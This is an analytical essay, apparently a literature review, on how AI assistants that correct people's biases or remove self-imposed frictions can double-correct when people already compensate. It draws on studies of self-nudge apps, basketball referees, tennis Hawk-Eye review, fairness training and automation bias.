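Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen (2023), in *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec*, followed 280 people for six weeks. On average, participants closed the target app after the interruption in 36 per cent of their attempts to open it. By the end, they tried to open the apps 37 per cent less often than in the first week. Together, these effects cut actual openings by 57 per cent. Participants also said they spent less time on the apps and were more satisfied with how they used them.

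There are reasons to be careful with these figures. Riedel has an obvious interest in the result. The 37 per cent compares people with their own first week. People may install such an app when their use is unusually high, so some of the fall might have happened anyway. But Grüning and colleagues also tested the app's three features separately in a preregistered online experiment, in which 500 participants could watch viral video clips. The option to back out reduced viewing the most. The delay also reduced it, but the message inviting people to think about what they were doing did not.

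Given this result, an assistant could probably shorten the wait and preserve much of the benefit, as long as it still asked the question. Pressing "continue" for the user would remove the step that produced most of that benefit.

A larger study suggests what happens when the pause is removed. Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues (2024), in *A Longitudinal In-the-Wild Investigation of Design Frictions to Prevent Smartphone Overuse*, analysed records from 1,039 existing users of one sec, covering about 13 weeks on average. Of these, 280 took at least one break from the app lasting more than two days. When they came back, they tried to open their target apps often at first, but the attempts dropped quickly. Haliburton and colleagues infer that use rose during the breaks, but one sec only recorded the attempts it interrupted, so they have no data on what people did while it was off.

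Even if use did rise, the breaks may not have caused it. People chose when to take them, most often starting on a Friday, and their attempts were already rising in the hours before. A free weekend might lead someone both to want more Instagram and to switch off the pause. An assistant that disabled the pause on an ordinary Tuesday could have a larger or smaller effect.

### Agents that act on a person's behalf

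None of these studies involved an AI agent, so we can only infer what happens when one tidies, orders, pays or clicks through for a person. The main difference from older software is that an agent can take steps the person would otherwise take herself, and many safeguards depend on her taking them. An agent that waits the required six seconds before opening an app complies with the rule but gives her no chance to change her mind.

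Buying things online raises the same problem. Suppose someone chooses not to save her card details with a shop, because fetching the card from another room gives her time to ask whether she needs the item. She has turned the shop's payment form into a safeguard by leaving it as it is. A purchasing agent that already has her card removes that delay. No setting shows the agent that she wants the delay, and she might not think to mention it, since all she did was decline an offer to save her details.

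Sadoff and colleagues found substantial differences between the groceries people chose in advance and those they chose on the spot. Someone who orders on Sunday for the whole week may be using the gap between ordering and eating to keep her meals healthy. An agent that offers to swap items until an hour before delivery shortens that gap. This would usually count as better service, and it is if she has since learned that guests are coming.

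Someone who pays her credit card bill by hand each month sees the total, which might act as a safeguard by leading her to spend less for a while afterwards. If an agent pays the bill, she avoids late fees but may stop noticing what she spends. This is only a plausible guess, whereas late fees are a certain cost for anyone who tends to forget to pay.

An agent can sometimes do better than the safeguard it replaces. Some users of one sec told Haliburton and colleagues that the pause got in the way when they had a good reason to open an app, and one found Instagram difficult because her friends messaged her in the same app she was overusing. An agent that brought her the messages without the feed would remove the friction while still helping her limit her use. Whittaker and Sidner suggested leaving one message from each conversation in the inbox and filing the rest, and marking messages that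 needed action so that they stayed in view. Both designs remove an inconvenience but keep the reminder or restraint it provided, which is possible only when the designer knows what the inconvenience was for.

### Friction that is only friction

One objection is that most friction protects nobody. A company that hides its cancellation button behind six screens is probably trying to keep its customers' money, and an assistant that clicks through those screens helps its user. People use assistants largely to avoid such obstacles, so an assistant that treated every delay as a possible means of self-control would be of little use.

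Even friction that has a purpose may serve it badly. Whittaker and Sidner found that the inbox worked as a reminder mainly for people who cleared it every day. They had about 43 items on average, few enough to fit on two screens. Users who never filed anything averaged over 3,000, so unfinished tasks soon scrolled out of sight. Some users admitted that they missed important ones. For people who never filed, a clear-out could have restored the reminders, provided that it kept unfinished tasks in view.

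Digital restraints have similar problems. *Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well-being outcomes* (2025) describes a randomised trial of Wellspent, an app that lets people set time limits on the social media apps they find most problematic. Participants spent less time on those apps, and their problematic smartphone use improved, but their problematic social media use and confidence in their own abilities did not improve significantly. *Restoring Engagement in Digital Self-Control Tools Using Nudge Reconfiguration Prompts* (2026) describes a study that recruited from 472 people who checked in daily with another self-control app. More than half of them, 252, received no nudges because they had switched them off or set the limit too high to trigger them. They may have decided that the nudges weren't worth the annoyance, or switching them off may have been the kind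 of lapse the app was meant to prevent.

Sometimes there may be no temptation to guard against. Danzer and Zeidler (2024), in *Present Bias in Choices over Food and Money*, studied 3,666 lunch choices at a college canteen and found no inconsistency over time in how healthy people's meals were. Within those meals, people balanced healthier dishes in one food category against less healthy ones in another. This is hard to reconcile with the large differences that Sadoff and colleagues found for groceries, unless present bias varies widely with the setting. If it does, one person could still need a detour around the donut shop while another takes it only out of habit.

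Usage records don't show whether a safeguard still works. In the data from Haliburton and colleagues, users opened the app in two-thirds of attempts, and they backed out less often as the weeks went by. This suggests that the safeguard was losing its effect, but users also made fewer attempts, so the pause may have stopped the absent-minded ones and left only those with a purpose. Users' own accounts support both explanations. One said they now usually continued because they had a reason for opening the app, while another had got used to the wait and found that it no longer stopped them as much.

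When an assistant can't tell whether a pause still works, it can at least compare the time that removing it would save with the time the user might lose. Users in that study made 13 or 14 attempts a day, and the pause averaged just under eight seconds, so it took up less than two minutes a day. Suppose that removing it saves two minutes, but leads to an extra hour on social media if the pause was still working. Removing it is then worthwhile only if the chance that it still works is below one in thirty, so an assistant would need to be very confident that the pause had stopped working before removing it.

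The translator's free Friday afternoon is different, because keeping it free means giving up hours of paid work. If filling it brings in four hours of paid work but causes eight hours' worth of trouble when she turns out to need the time, then filling it is worthwhile only if the chance that she needs it is less than one in two. The assistant could easily be right to offer the slot to a client in a quiet month but wrong to offer it in a week when she has three jobs due.

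## How people correct themselves and how they react to outside correction

People have to guess how biased they are, and they may compensate more or less once someone else starts correcting them. In the calculations so far, compensation was mostly a known amount that stayed the same when help arrived. Researchers have studied both how people estimate their own bias and how they react to outside correction, using warnings, payments, press coverage and line-calling cameras, but not the kind of AI assistant that manages a calendar.

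### Correcting for the bias people think they have

In the 1990s, the psychologists Duane Wegener and Richard Petty developed the *flexible correction model* to explain how people try to remove bias from their own judgments. According to the model, people adjust their judgments based on what they believe is biasing them, in which direction and by how much. A teacher may mark a friend's son down if she fears favouring him, or up if she fears being too hard on him, whatever her actual bias.

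A person sets her correction *c* to match the bias she believes she has, which may differ from her actual bias *b*. If she thinks her bias is half its real size, half of it remains. If she thinks it is twice its real size, she ends up just as far off in the opposite direction. If she has no bias but believes she does, her correction creates one.

According to *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment* (Petty, Wegener and White, 1998), people correct for a bias only if they look for possible biases, find one, have some idea of its direction and size, and are willing and able to adjust for it. A person who wants to be accurate still won't correct for a bias she doesn't notice. The paper describes an earlier experiment in which a good mood made students like an advertised product more, even when they had a reason to think about it carefully, because the mood made their thoughts about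 it more favourable.

Their first experiment tested 120 students at Ohio State University. The students read an interview in which a college official, who had previously worked at the rival University of Michigan, either praised or disparaged Ohio State's students. They then read his speech in favour of an exam that everyone would have to pass to graduate. Before giving their opinions of the exam, half of the students received a warning not to let their view of the speaker influence them.

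Without the warning, students supported the exam more when they had read the likable version of the speaker. On a scale where zero was average, their support was 0.18 for the likable version and −0.35 for the dislikable one, a gap of 0.53. With the warning, support was −0.07 for the likable version and 0.23 for the dislikable one, a gap of 0.30 in the opposite direction. The students had therefore adjusted by about one and a half times the original gap. That ratio is only a rough guide, since the original gap was only marginally significant, and Petty and colleagues describe the reversal as slight.

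The second experiment, with 56 students, is closer to double correction. Some students had good reason to read the speech carefully, because it proposed introducing the exam the following year. For the others, the exam was ten years away, and they also had to memorise a seven-digit number while they read. On a scale from −16 to 16, the distracted readers rated the exam 12.14 if the speaker was likable and 6.00 if he wasn't. The careful readers rated it 9.00 and 8.43, so the speaker's likability hardly affected their ratings.

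Petty and colleagues gave half of each group a similar warning. The careful readers had almost no bias to remove, because reading carefully had already dealt with it, but they corrected about as much as the distracted readers did. A warning suited to biased readers therefore gave them the opposite bias, and they found the dislikable speaker the more persuasive of the two. There were only about seven students in each condition, so the study shows that the effect can happen but doesn't give a good estimate of its size.

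The students made the second correction themselves, after a short written warning. An assistant could presumably cause the same overshoot without changing a person's figures. If it tells someone reading job applications that people favour candidates they like, she may mark down a likable candidate she had judged fairly.

People's accounts of their own corrections are also unreliable. Students who were not warned still rated their effort to ignore their feelings about the speaker at 6.9 out of 11, compared with 8.2 for students who were warned. Yet the unwarned students who were distracted while reading were clearly influenced by him.

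Partway through the study, Michigan beat a previously undefeated Ohio State football team, so Petty and colleagues analysed the later sessions separately. Students in those sessions said they had made less effort to ignore their feelings about the speaker, and the warning had no effect on them. Petty and colleagues suggest that people may not correct for a dislike that is strong and seems justified. A person can therefore stop compensating for reasons unrelated to the assistant, and an assistant that had learned to leave her judgments alone would then correct too little.

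Some corrections are also automatic. In *Self-control in action*, Fishbach and Shah (2006) timed people as they pushed or pulled a lever in response to words and other prompts about goals, such as studying, and temptations, such as partying. People were quicker to push temptations away and to pull goals towards themselves. Petty and colleagues expect corrections to become less conscious with practice. The translator may have padded her estimates for so long that the padded figure is the first one that comes to mind.

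### Basketball referees before and after the headlines

Few studies have measured a bias in people's ordinary work both before and after they learned about it, but one did so with professional basketball referees in the United States. Price and Wolfers had found that players received more fouls when the referees were of a different race. Their analysis reached the front page of the New York Times in May 2007, and star players commented on it. *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias* (Pope, Price and Wolfers, 2014) then compared the seasons before and after the publicity.

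The measure is the number of extra fouls a player receives, per 48 minutes played, when all the referees are of the other race instead of his own. It allows for some players committing more fouls and some referees being stricter with everyone.

| Seasons starting in | Extra fouls per 48 minutes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–2002 | 0.182 | 0.062 |
| 2003–2006 | 0.230 | 0.093 |
| 2007–2010 | −0.0002 | 0.089 |

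Players averaged about four and a half fouls per 48 minutes, so the bias had amounted to 4 or 5 per cent of a player's fouls. The raw counts changed similarly. Before the publicity, the difference between white and black players' fouls was 0.73 with no white referees and 0.44 with three. Afterwards it stayed between 0.42 and 0.48 however many of the referees were white.

Suppose the league had fitted a correction to the 2003–2006 seasons and, in autumn 2007, introduced software that offset 0.23 fouls whenever the whole crew was of the other race. Sixteen seasons of consistent data would have supported the correction, but by these estimates it would have created a bias of 0.23 fouls in the opposite direction.

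The estimate of −0.0002 for the bias after 2007 is imprecise. Its standard error is 0.089, so the true bias could plausibly have been anywhere between −0.17 and 0.17. A correction of 0.23 would still have helped if the remaining bias was above 0.115, which is inside that range, so the software would probably, but not certainly, have done harm. The fall from 0.230 to zero is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, though Pope and colleagues also report a break in 2007 when they estimated the bias year by year.

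Pope and colleagues looked for other explanations for the fall in referees' bias and found little support for them. Of 66 regular referees, 55 stayed, and the eleven who left or cut back had been no more biased than the rest. The newcomers were no less biased than their colleagues. The share of mixed-race crews rose until 2007 and then fell slightly. League administrators said they had not discussed the study with referees or changed their training or incentives. In 2014, Pope and colleagues concluded that individual referees had most likely changed how they made decisions. The journal version of *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias* is more cautious and adds that players may have adjusted or that institutional pressure may have changed the referees' behaviour. A correction fitted to the earlier seasons would have been out of date in any of these cases.

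If the referees did correct themselves, their accuracy is surprising. *Correcting Biases Once You've Identified Them*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, points out that a known bias can still be hard to subtract. Its example is a softball player who swings too late but can't simply decide to swing half a second sooner without spoiling the rest of the swing. Referees also have to decide in a split second, and none of them could have called 0.23 fewer fouls on purpose. Some may have overcorrected while others did nothing, and an average residual of zero would hide this because their errors would cancel out.

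### Doing less when someone else helps

The referees learned about their bias from the press and had no tool to correct it for them. People who receive help may do less themselves. The psychologists Fishbach and Trope tested this in 2005 in experiments with students. Rizzo and Whitman cite the experiments as evidence that a policy can change the self-control it is meant to supplement.

One experiment offered students a diagnostic test of their reading skills. Some students heard that the test was boring, and others that it was interesting. When no one put pressure on them, the students who expected a boring test rated it as more valuable than those who expected an interesting one. Fishbach and Trope call this *counteractive self-control*, in which people strengthen their own motivation for something worthwhile when they expect to be tempted to avoid it. But students who decided about the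 boring test in front of the experimenter took it because of the social pressure and did not raise their rating of it.

Another experiment offered students a test of mental abilities at either 9 p.m. or 1 a.m. Half of them would receive $20 for taking it. The unpaid students rated the test as more important when it was at 1 a.m., but the paid students did not. A further experiment found a similar trade-off between students' own motivation to study and their parents' expectations.

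These results are suggestive, but they come from students making single decisions about tests and studying. The payment result also has other possible explanations. For example, an offer of $20 may suggest that a test isn't worth taking for its own sake. And the experiments measured how much people valued an activity, which is quite different from how many hours a translator adds to an estimate. *Linking Diverse Resources to Action Control* (2016) makes a broader theoretical argument that money and other people's support can partly replace self-control, and that having them may affect how willing people are to exert it.

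In the experiments, people also compensate in a way that an honest assistant could easily undo. A student who persuades herself that a boring test is very valuable is arguably exaggerating a little. If she asks an assistant how useful the test is and gets a sober answer, she may skip it. Someone on a diet who likes to think that cake has more calories than it does is in a similar position, though she may still prefer to know the truth.

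When people correct themselves less because help has arrived, they overshoot less, but a small reduction can still leave them worse off than they were without help. Suppose someone has a bias of ten hours and removes eight, which leaves an error of two. An assistant then corrects the full ten. If she changes nothing, she is off by eight in the other direction. If she gives up half an hour of her own correction for every hour the assistant adds, she gives up five and is off by three. If she gives up all eight, she is exactly right. She has to give up at least six to be no worse off than she was before the assistant helped.

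The students in Fishbach and Trope's experiments could see the experimenter, or knew about the payment before they rated the test, so the results are not evidence that people would adjust to a correction an assistant makes without telling them.

### Tennis umpires under review

People can also respond to correction by changing which mistakes they make. The best field evidence comes from professional tennis, which in 2006 began letting players challenge calls using Hawk-Eye, a multi-camera system that calculates where the ball landed. Officials still make the first call without seeing Hawk-Eye's result. If a player challenges a call and Hawk-Eye's result contradicts it, the stadium screen shows the official's mistake to everyone and the call is reversed.

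Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, compared officials' first calls in 109 men's singles tennis matches without Hawk-Eye review and 589 with it. This was possible because Hawk-Eye was already recording where balls landed at some tournaments before players could challenge calls. When a ball landed up to 20 millimetres outside the line, officials under review were 8.6 percentage points more likely to wrongly call it "in". When it landed up to 20 millimetres inside, they were 4.1 points less likely to wrongly call it "out".

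Almog and colleagues think the officials were avoiding the more awkward kind of reversal. If Hawk-Eye overturns an "in" call during a rally, the ball was out and the point is settled. A mistaken "out" call has already stopped play, so the umpire has to judge whether the player could have returned the ball, and then award the point or replay it. Either decision may start an argument. By calling more close balls "in", officials could avoid some of these arguments, but they would also call more balls "in" that were actually out.

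The officials did not become careless under review, as far as the data show. When the ball landed within 100 millimetres of the line, their first calls were wrong 1.1 percentage points less often, a difference small enough to be chance. This seems to contrast with the students, who made less effort when the pressure came from someone else. But Hawk-Eye showed officials' mistakes to a stadium, which gave them a reason to take care. An assistant that corrects someone's schedule without telling her gives her no such reason, so she might rely on it more than the officials relied on Hawk-Eye.

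Tournaments did not adopt the system at random, and only seven of the 35 in the data had no review. When Almog and colleagues compare the same events with and without review, the shift in errors is still sizeable, but the estimate is less precise. They also cite two 2026 studies of baseball's new challenge system, which found that umpires adjusted their decisions as well.

The officials' reaction changes the value of the review technology. Almog and colleagues calculate that if all uncorrected mistakes are equally harmful and reversals do no harm, the reaction justifies spending about 32 per cent more on review than an estimate that assumes officials behave as before. If an uncorrected mistaken "in" call does more than about four times as much harm as a mistaken "out" call, the reaction makes review less valuable than that estimate suggests. The makers of an AI assistant could misjudge its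 value in the same way if they tested it on the assumption that people would keep their old habits.

Hawk-Eye is unlikely to cause double correction, because it measures where each ball landed and replaces the call. It doesn't need to know how biased officials usually are. A system without cameras, whose makers knew only that officials used to call too many close balls "out", might change a fixed share of those calls to "in". If the officials had already started leaning towards "in" themselves, the two corrections would add up. The translator's assistant is more like the system without cameras, since it can't measure how long a job takes until she has done it.

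### Two correctors and one error

After Hawk-Eye publicly overturned an individual call, tennis officials also shifted away from that type of mistake on their next close calls, especially if they had wrongly called a ball out. When people adjust to their latest mistake, an assistant that adjusts for the same mistake can make the total correction too large.

Suppose that after each round, the person corrects a fraction *p* of the last error and the assistant corrects a fraction *q*, neither seeing what the other has done. Both keep their earlier adjustments. If the last error was *e*, the next one is

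*e* × (1 − *p* − *q*)

so each round multiplies the error by one minus the sum of the fractions.

| Person's fraction | Assistant's fraction | Multiplier | Errors, starting from 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 10, 3, 0.9, 0.27 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 10, 4, 1.6, 0.64 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.4 | 10, −4, 1.6, −0.64 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 10, −10, 10, −10 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | −1.4 | 10, −14, 19.6, −27.4 |

For example, suppose the translator has a run of similar jobs and her first schedule is ten hours too short. She and her assistant each correct 70% of the error, so each adds seven hours to the next schedule, which makes it four hours too long. Each then takes off 2.8 hours, and the third schedule is 1.6 hours too short. The errors shrink, but more slowly than if she had corrected them alone. If both correct the whole error every time, the schedules alternate between ten hours too long and ten hours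 too short. The errors grow if the fractions they correct add up to more than two.

The rule about twice the residual bias applies to each round. After the translator corrects 0.7 of an error, 0.3 of it remains, so the assistant makes the next error larger if it corrects for more than 0.6 of the original error. If both correct for the same fraction, the next error is larger than if only one of them had corrected once that fraction is more than two-thirds.

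The problem arises because the translator and the assistant make their corrections at the same time. If they took turns, each seeing the result of the other's last change, and each corrected 0.7 of the remaining error, the error would fall from 10 to 3 to 0.9. If the fraction were one, the first correction would remove the whole error.

In real work the errors never die out, because some jobs run long by chance. Suppose chance alone gives the error a standard deviation of five hours. If the translator had the right margin and left it alone, her typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) would be five hours. If she keeps correcting 0.7 of each error, it settles at about 6.2 hours, because she is partly reacting to luck. If the assistant also corrects 0.7 of each error at the same time, it settles at about 9.1 hours. If both corrected each error in full, the typical error would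 keep growing.

People are unlikely to follow the formula for long. A translator whose schedules swing from ten hours short to ten hours long would probably notice within a few jobs and stop adjusting, and the assistant could then correct the error alone. If she had only one large job every few months, she might instead conclude that her work is unpredictable. The swings could also make her trust her own judgment less, even though her corrections would have worked without the assistant's.

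### When the person stops and the help goes away

The translator can avoid both the overshoot and the swings by leaving the padding to her assistant, which turns her ten-hour guess into the correct fifteen. But the assistant may later stop adding the extra half because she changes software or an update removes the feature. If she doesn't notice or doesn't start padding again, her estimates will be as biased as they were before she learned to compensate, and she will schedule ten hours for a job that takes fifteen.

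She may also have lost track of how much to add. When she padded her own estimates, she could compare them with her finishing times and adjust the margin. While the assistant makes the schedules, she sees only whether they are right. If she has since moved to harder texts that take twice as long as she guesses, the assistant may have learned this without her finding out.

The handover can also happen gradually. Suppose someone has a bias of ten and removes six herself, and the assistant correctly removes the other four. She relaxes and removes only three, which leaves an error of three, so the assistant raises its correction to seven. She then stops correcting altogether, which again leaves an error of three, and the assistant raises its correction to ten. The error never exceeds three, so the assistant's records would show it performing well. But if someone switches it off, the error is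 ten, compared with four before she had the assistant.

Rizzo and Whitman describe a similar process for subsidies. If people respond to a subsidy by controlling themselves less, this becomes an argument for a larger subsidy, and the process might continue until the subsidy has replaced self-control entirely. This is their prediction about policy; they did not observe it. Fishbach and Trope's experiments, as Rizzo and Whitman describe them, don't settle the matter either, because they compared students with and without outside control and did not follow anyone after the control ended.

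Rizzo and Whitman also make the stronger claim that outside control in one part of life can weaken self-control in others. They compare self-control to a fund that can run out in the short term, and to a muscle that exercise strengthens in the long term. They cite an experiment in which two weeks of practising self-control improved performance on a later, unrelated task. This work belongs to research on *ego depletion*, the idea that self-control draws on a limited supply. Two large replication projects, published in 2016 and 2021, each tested ego depletion in more than twenty laboratories and found effects close to zero. So there is little reason to think that an assistant that pads the translator's estimates will make her worse at sticking to a diet.

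A person can lose a particular habit even if that theory is wrong. The translator only has to stop padding and not start again. Skills may also fade. Almog and colleagues cite Cho (2024), which studied skill depreciation among baseball umpires after they received automated assistance.

Giving up a compensation can still make sense if the assistant is reliable and likely to remain available. The risk is greater for safeguards that take time to rebuild. She can start padding her estimates again the day she notices the assistant has stopped correcting them, but if she has let a client get used to booking her Friday afternoons, it may take her months to get them back.

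## What AI systems that debias people measure

A debiasing system is less likely to cause double correction if it measures a person's residual bias than if it relies on a figure for people in general. Researchers have tested several AI systems that try to make people's judgments less biased, but none of the tests was designed to detect double correction, and it could have gone unnoticed in some of them.

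### Training people who were already trying to be fair

*Fair Machine Guidance to Enhance Fair Decision Making in Biased People* (Yang, Yamashita and colleagues, 2024) tested a system that teaches people to judge others more evenly. Participants played a landlord looking for tenants with high incomes, or a credit examiner looking for risky borrowers. The unfairness score was the share of one group that a participant rated favourably minus the share of a second group rated favourably. A landlord who expects 25 per cent of white applicants and 12 per cent of non-white applicants to have high incomes scores 0.13. Zero means equal treatment, and a negative score means the participant favoured the second group.

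Everyone first judged 100 profiles, with instructions to be fair and to pick the same proportion from each group, so the score measured the bias that remained under those instructions. Of the 459 people who took this test, 99 completed the main experiment, all with scores of at least 0.03. Yang and colleagues also excluded people whose judgments were already fairer than those of the model that would teach them. The minimum score and this exclusion both protect against double correction, but a product offered to everyone would need similar screening.

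The screening probably let some unbiased people through. If an unbiased person had a 20 per cent chance of rating any profile as a high earner, the share mentioned in the instructions, and made each rating independently, her score would have a standard deviation of about 0.08 with about 37 white and 63 non-white profiles. She would then reach 0.03 by chance about one time in three. Scores would vary less among people who deliberately balanced their numbers, but some of the 99 may still have had little bias to remove.

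About half of the participants saw only their own percentages for the two groups. The others also received guidance based on their answers. The system estimated which attributes each person was relying on, built a fairer version of their criteria and showed them both versions side by side. It also showed them five of their own decisions that the fairer version would have reversed. Participants went through this five times, judging 20 profiles after each round, and then judged 100 profiles in a final test.

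Unfairness fell for many people in both groups, with no significant difference between them. Every participant received at least the percentages, so there was no untreated group for comparison. Some of the fall may be due to chance, because people chosen for high scores tend to score lower the next time.

Yang and colleagues report that some participants overcorrected, but not how many. Most participants tried to be fairer by giving priority to non-white or female applicants. The guidance showed them which criteria to change, but not how much to change them. One participant said that the effort to be fair had led to preferential treatment.

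### Giving people time to disagree with an AI

In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied *anchoring bias*, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. In their experiments, the first answer was an AI's prediction of whether a student would pass a class. They measured the bias by how often people agreed with the AI, and tried to reduce it by giving people more time.

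In the first experiment, the experimenters told 47 people that the AI was 85 per cent accurate. Only 58 per cent of the 36 predictions these people saw were right, partly because the experimenters had reversed eight of them. People rejected 48 per cent of the reversed predictions when they had ten seconds and 67 per cent when they had 25.

The second experiment had 479 participants and an AI that was right 60 per cent of the time. Some participants had 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and ten seconds when it was high, and some of these also saw whether its confidence was low or high. Others had about 18 seconds for every prediction. When the AI was wrong and its confidence was low, the participants who saw its confidence gave the right answer 43.8 per cent of the time, compared with 36.4 per cent for those who had about 18 seconds.

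Overall accuracy was 61.9 per cent for the people who saw the AI's confidence and 61.5 per cent for those with constant time. The AI was wrong and unconfident in about a quarter of the test cases, so a gain of 7.4 points on those cases should have raised overall accuracy by nearly two points. It rose by only 0.4, so the people who saw the AI's confidence must have done slightly worse on the other cases. The overall difference could easily be chance, but the 7.4-point gain clearly overstates the benefit.

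People given varying time limits but not told how confident the AI was agreed with its confident predictions 84 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent under a constant time limit. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that these participants came to distrust the AI because they always got extra time when its confidence was low, which may have made it seem worse than it was.

Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, objects that people who hear that an AI is 85 per cent accurate have good reason to follow it. He also points out that the groups that followed wrong advice less tended to follow right advice less too. This is a serious problem for measuring bias by agreement, because any increase in disagreement then looks like progress. Someone who already rejects too many AI predictions out of distrust would receive the same extra time as someone who accepts them all.

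### Anchored reviewers and misread charts

People's earlier decisions can also anchor their later ones. In *AI-Moderated Decision-Making*, Echterhoff, Yarmand and McAuley (2022) analysed decisions by 117 reviewers of applications to an American graduate programme, and online workers' product ratings. After a long run of rejections, reviewers seemed more likely to accept a weak applicant. To detect this, Echterhoff and colleagues trained a classifier that predicted decisions from the applicants' files but not from the order in which reviewers had read them.

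Their first method adjusts decisions afterwards. It estimates the chance that a reviewer was anchored from the number of decisions since she last accepted someone, using a curve fitted to the data as a whole. Two reviewers who have each rejected ten applicants in a row get the same estimate, even if one of them knows about the effect and has been guarding against it. The method then applies this rule:

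adjusted decision = (anchored AND classifier accepts) OR reviewer accepts

If acceptance is coded as 1, the rule can turn a rejection into an acceptance but never the reverse. This is odd because Echterhoff and colleagues describe reviewers as too lenient after a run of rejections, and the rule cannot reverse a lenient reviewer's acceptances. If a reviewer has made herself stricter to compensate, the rule can only overturn her rejections. The method still increased agreement with the reference decisions by 2 per cent for admissions and 5 per cent for products, presumably by correcting some wrongful rejections.

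The second method chooses which item a reviewer sees next, to make anchoring less likely. A neural network tracks the reviewer's own decisions, so any compensation that affects those decisions can also affect its estimate. In a test with product reviews, this method increased agreement by 7 per cent. The reviewer sees only the next item, so she has no reason to relax any correction she was already making.

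Bias is easier to measure when the right answer is a number. People tend to place the average height of a line chart too low, and *Can AI Mitigate Human Perceptual Biases?* (Geuy, Rising and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an AI could reduce this bias. Six volunteers each estimated the average for 15 charts alone and for 35 after briefly seeing a line at the AI's estimate. The AI was very accurate, although the experimenters added a little random error to its line. The volunteers' average error was −6.14 without the line and −5.96 with it, and the difference was not statistically significant.

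One volunteer tried to match the red line and another ignored it. The line marked the answer itself, as Hawk-Eye does, so it could cause double correction only if someone matched it and then added their usual adjustment.

The systems differ mainly in how much their corrections depend on the person receiving them:

| System | What counts as bias | What sets the correction | What the person sees | People past the target |
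|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Gap between groups in favourable ratings | Her own answers, after instructions to be fair | The feedback and any guidance | Mentioned but not counted |
| Rastogi and colleagues | Agreement with the AI | The AI's confidence | The time limit, and in one group the AI's confidence | Averages for each group |
| Echterhoff and colleagues, adjusting decisions | Dependence on earlier decisions | A curve fitted to all the data, and a classifier | Nothing while she decides | Main results are averages |
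| Echterhoff and colleagues, choosing the order | Dependence on earlier decisions | Her own decisions so far | Only the next item | Main results are averages |
| Geuy and colleagues | Distance from the true average | The AI's estimate of the answer | The line, but not that an AI drew it | All volunteers pooled |

### How an average can hide harm

Suppose four people take fairness training. Two start with an unfairness score of 0.05 and two with 0.30, and the training lowers everyone's score by 0.15. The average falls from 0.175 to 0.025, which looks like near-complete success, but the first two people are now at −0.10, twice as far from equal treatment as when they started. They may have started close to zero because they were already correcting themselves, like the people who compensate fully in the earlier half-and-half example.

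Ignoring the sign of each score gives a less misleading average, which falls only from 0.175 to 0.125. This average still doesn't show that two of the four people are worse off.

Yang and colleagues plotted each participant's score before and after the training, which is much more informative than an average. They drew a line where the two scores are equal and described any point below it as an improvement. But scores can be negative, so someone who went from 0.05 to −0.10 would also count as improved, even though their score ended up farther from zero.

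A second line would solve this, drawn where the final score is the negative of the initial score, such as −0.05 for someone who began at 0.05. People between the two lines ended up closer to equal treatment, while those below the second line ended up further from it than they began, because their scores moved by more than twice their residual bias. Anyone with the published plot could draw this line and count the people below it.

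Luck would still put some people on the wrong side of a cutoff. One remedy is to use half of a person's first 100 answers to decide whether she enters the study, and the other half to measure her starting score. The luck that got her in would then no longer inflate that score. The score would be noisier because it would rest on only 50 answers, so a longer first test would help.

The chart study's pooled results could hide large differences between volunteers. Without the red line, 77 of the 90 estimates were too low and 13 were not. Perhaps each volunteer avoided the usual error about twice. Or one volunteer, knowing that charts mislead her, may have raised her estimates to compensate on 13 of her 15 charts. An assistant that raised everyone's estimates by six points would help in the first case but make that volunteer's estimates worse in the second. Each person's average error would show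 which case was closer to the truth.

A useful analysis of the anchoring experiments would separate each person's agreement with right predictions from their agreement with wrong ones. This would show whether extra time makes people better at telling the two apart, so that they reject more of only the wrong predictions, or just more distrustful, so that they reject more of both. The first experiment has too little data to show this for individuals, because each person saw only two reversed predictions at each time limit. In the second, different people received different treatments, so the best available comparison is between the spread of results in each group.

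### When overseers trust an AI too little

Warnings about AI can also cause double correction. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable human overseers to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, warn that measures against this bias may lead overseers to discount the AI's output too much. If overseers did this systematically, they would have a new bias against the AI.

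Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the law could give providers an incentive to design systems that make overseers overcorrect, since that may seem the safer way to comply. The organisation using the system and the people it makes decisions about would suffer the consequences. Laux and Ruschemeier make a legal argument and do not measure overseers. But an overseer who has caught a system making mistakes may already check its output carefully, and a warning written for someone who trusts it completely could make her reject good advice.

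*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) suggests that such people could be common when an AI has an obvious flaw. In its experiment, 46 people decided from symptoms whether patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, after being told that dengue was very rare. Participants gave an answer, saw an AI's advice and could then change their answer. One AI had learned from balanced data and the other mostly from dengue cases. The experimenters chose the examples so that each AI was right half the time.

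With the dengue-heavy AI, 39 of the 46 participants relied mainly on their own judgment. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, participants switched to the AI's answer 12 per cent of the time on average, compared with 55 per cent for the balanced AI. They were compensating for a flaw in the tool, but also rejecting most of its useful advice. A warning against over-reliance would probably have made them reject even more of it.

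The same participants still picked up some of the AI's bias. Advice from the dengue-heavy AI raised the odds that they would choose dengue over a cold by more than half, while advice from the balanced AI lowered them by about a fifth. Over repeated trials with the dengue-heavy AI, the choices people made before seeing its advice also shifted toward dengue. So someone can reject too much of an AI's advice in individual cases and still pick up its general tendency.

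This drift also makes a person's bias harder to measure. An assistant might treat her first answer as her independent judgment, even though the assistant's earlier advice has already influenced that answer. A baseline recorded before she starts using the assistant would avoid this, but it would become out of date if she later changed how she compensates.

### Studies of language models

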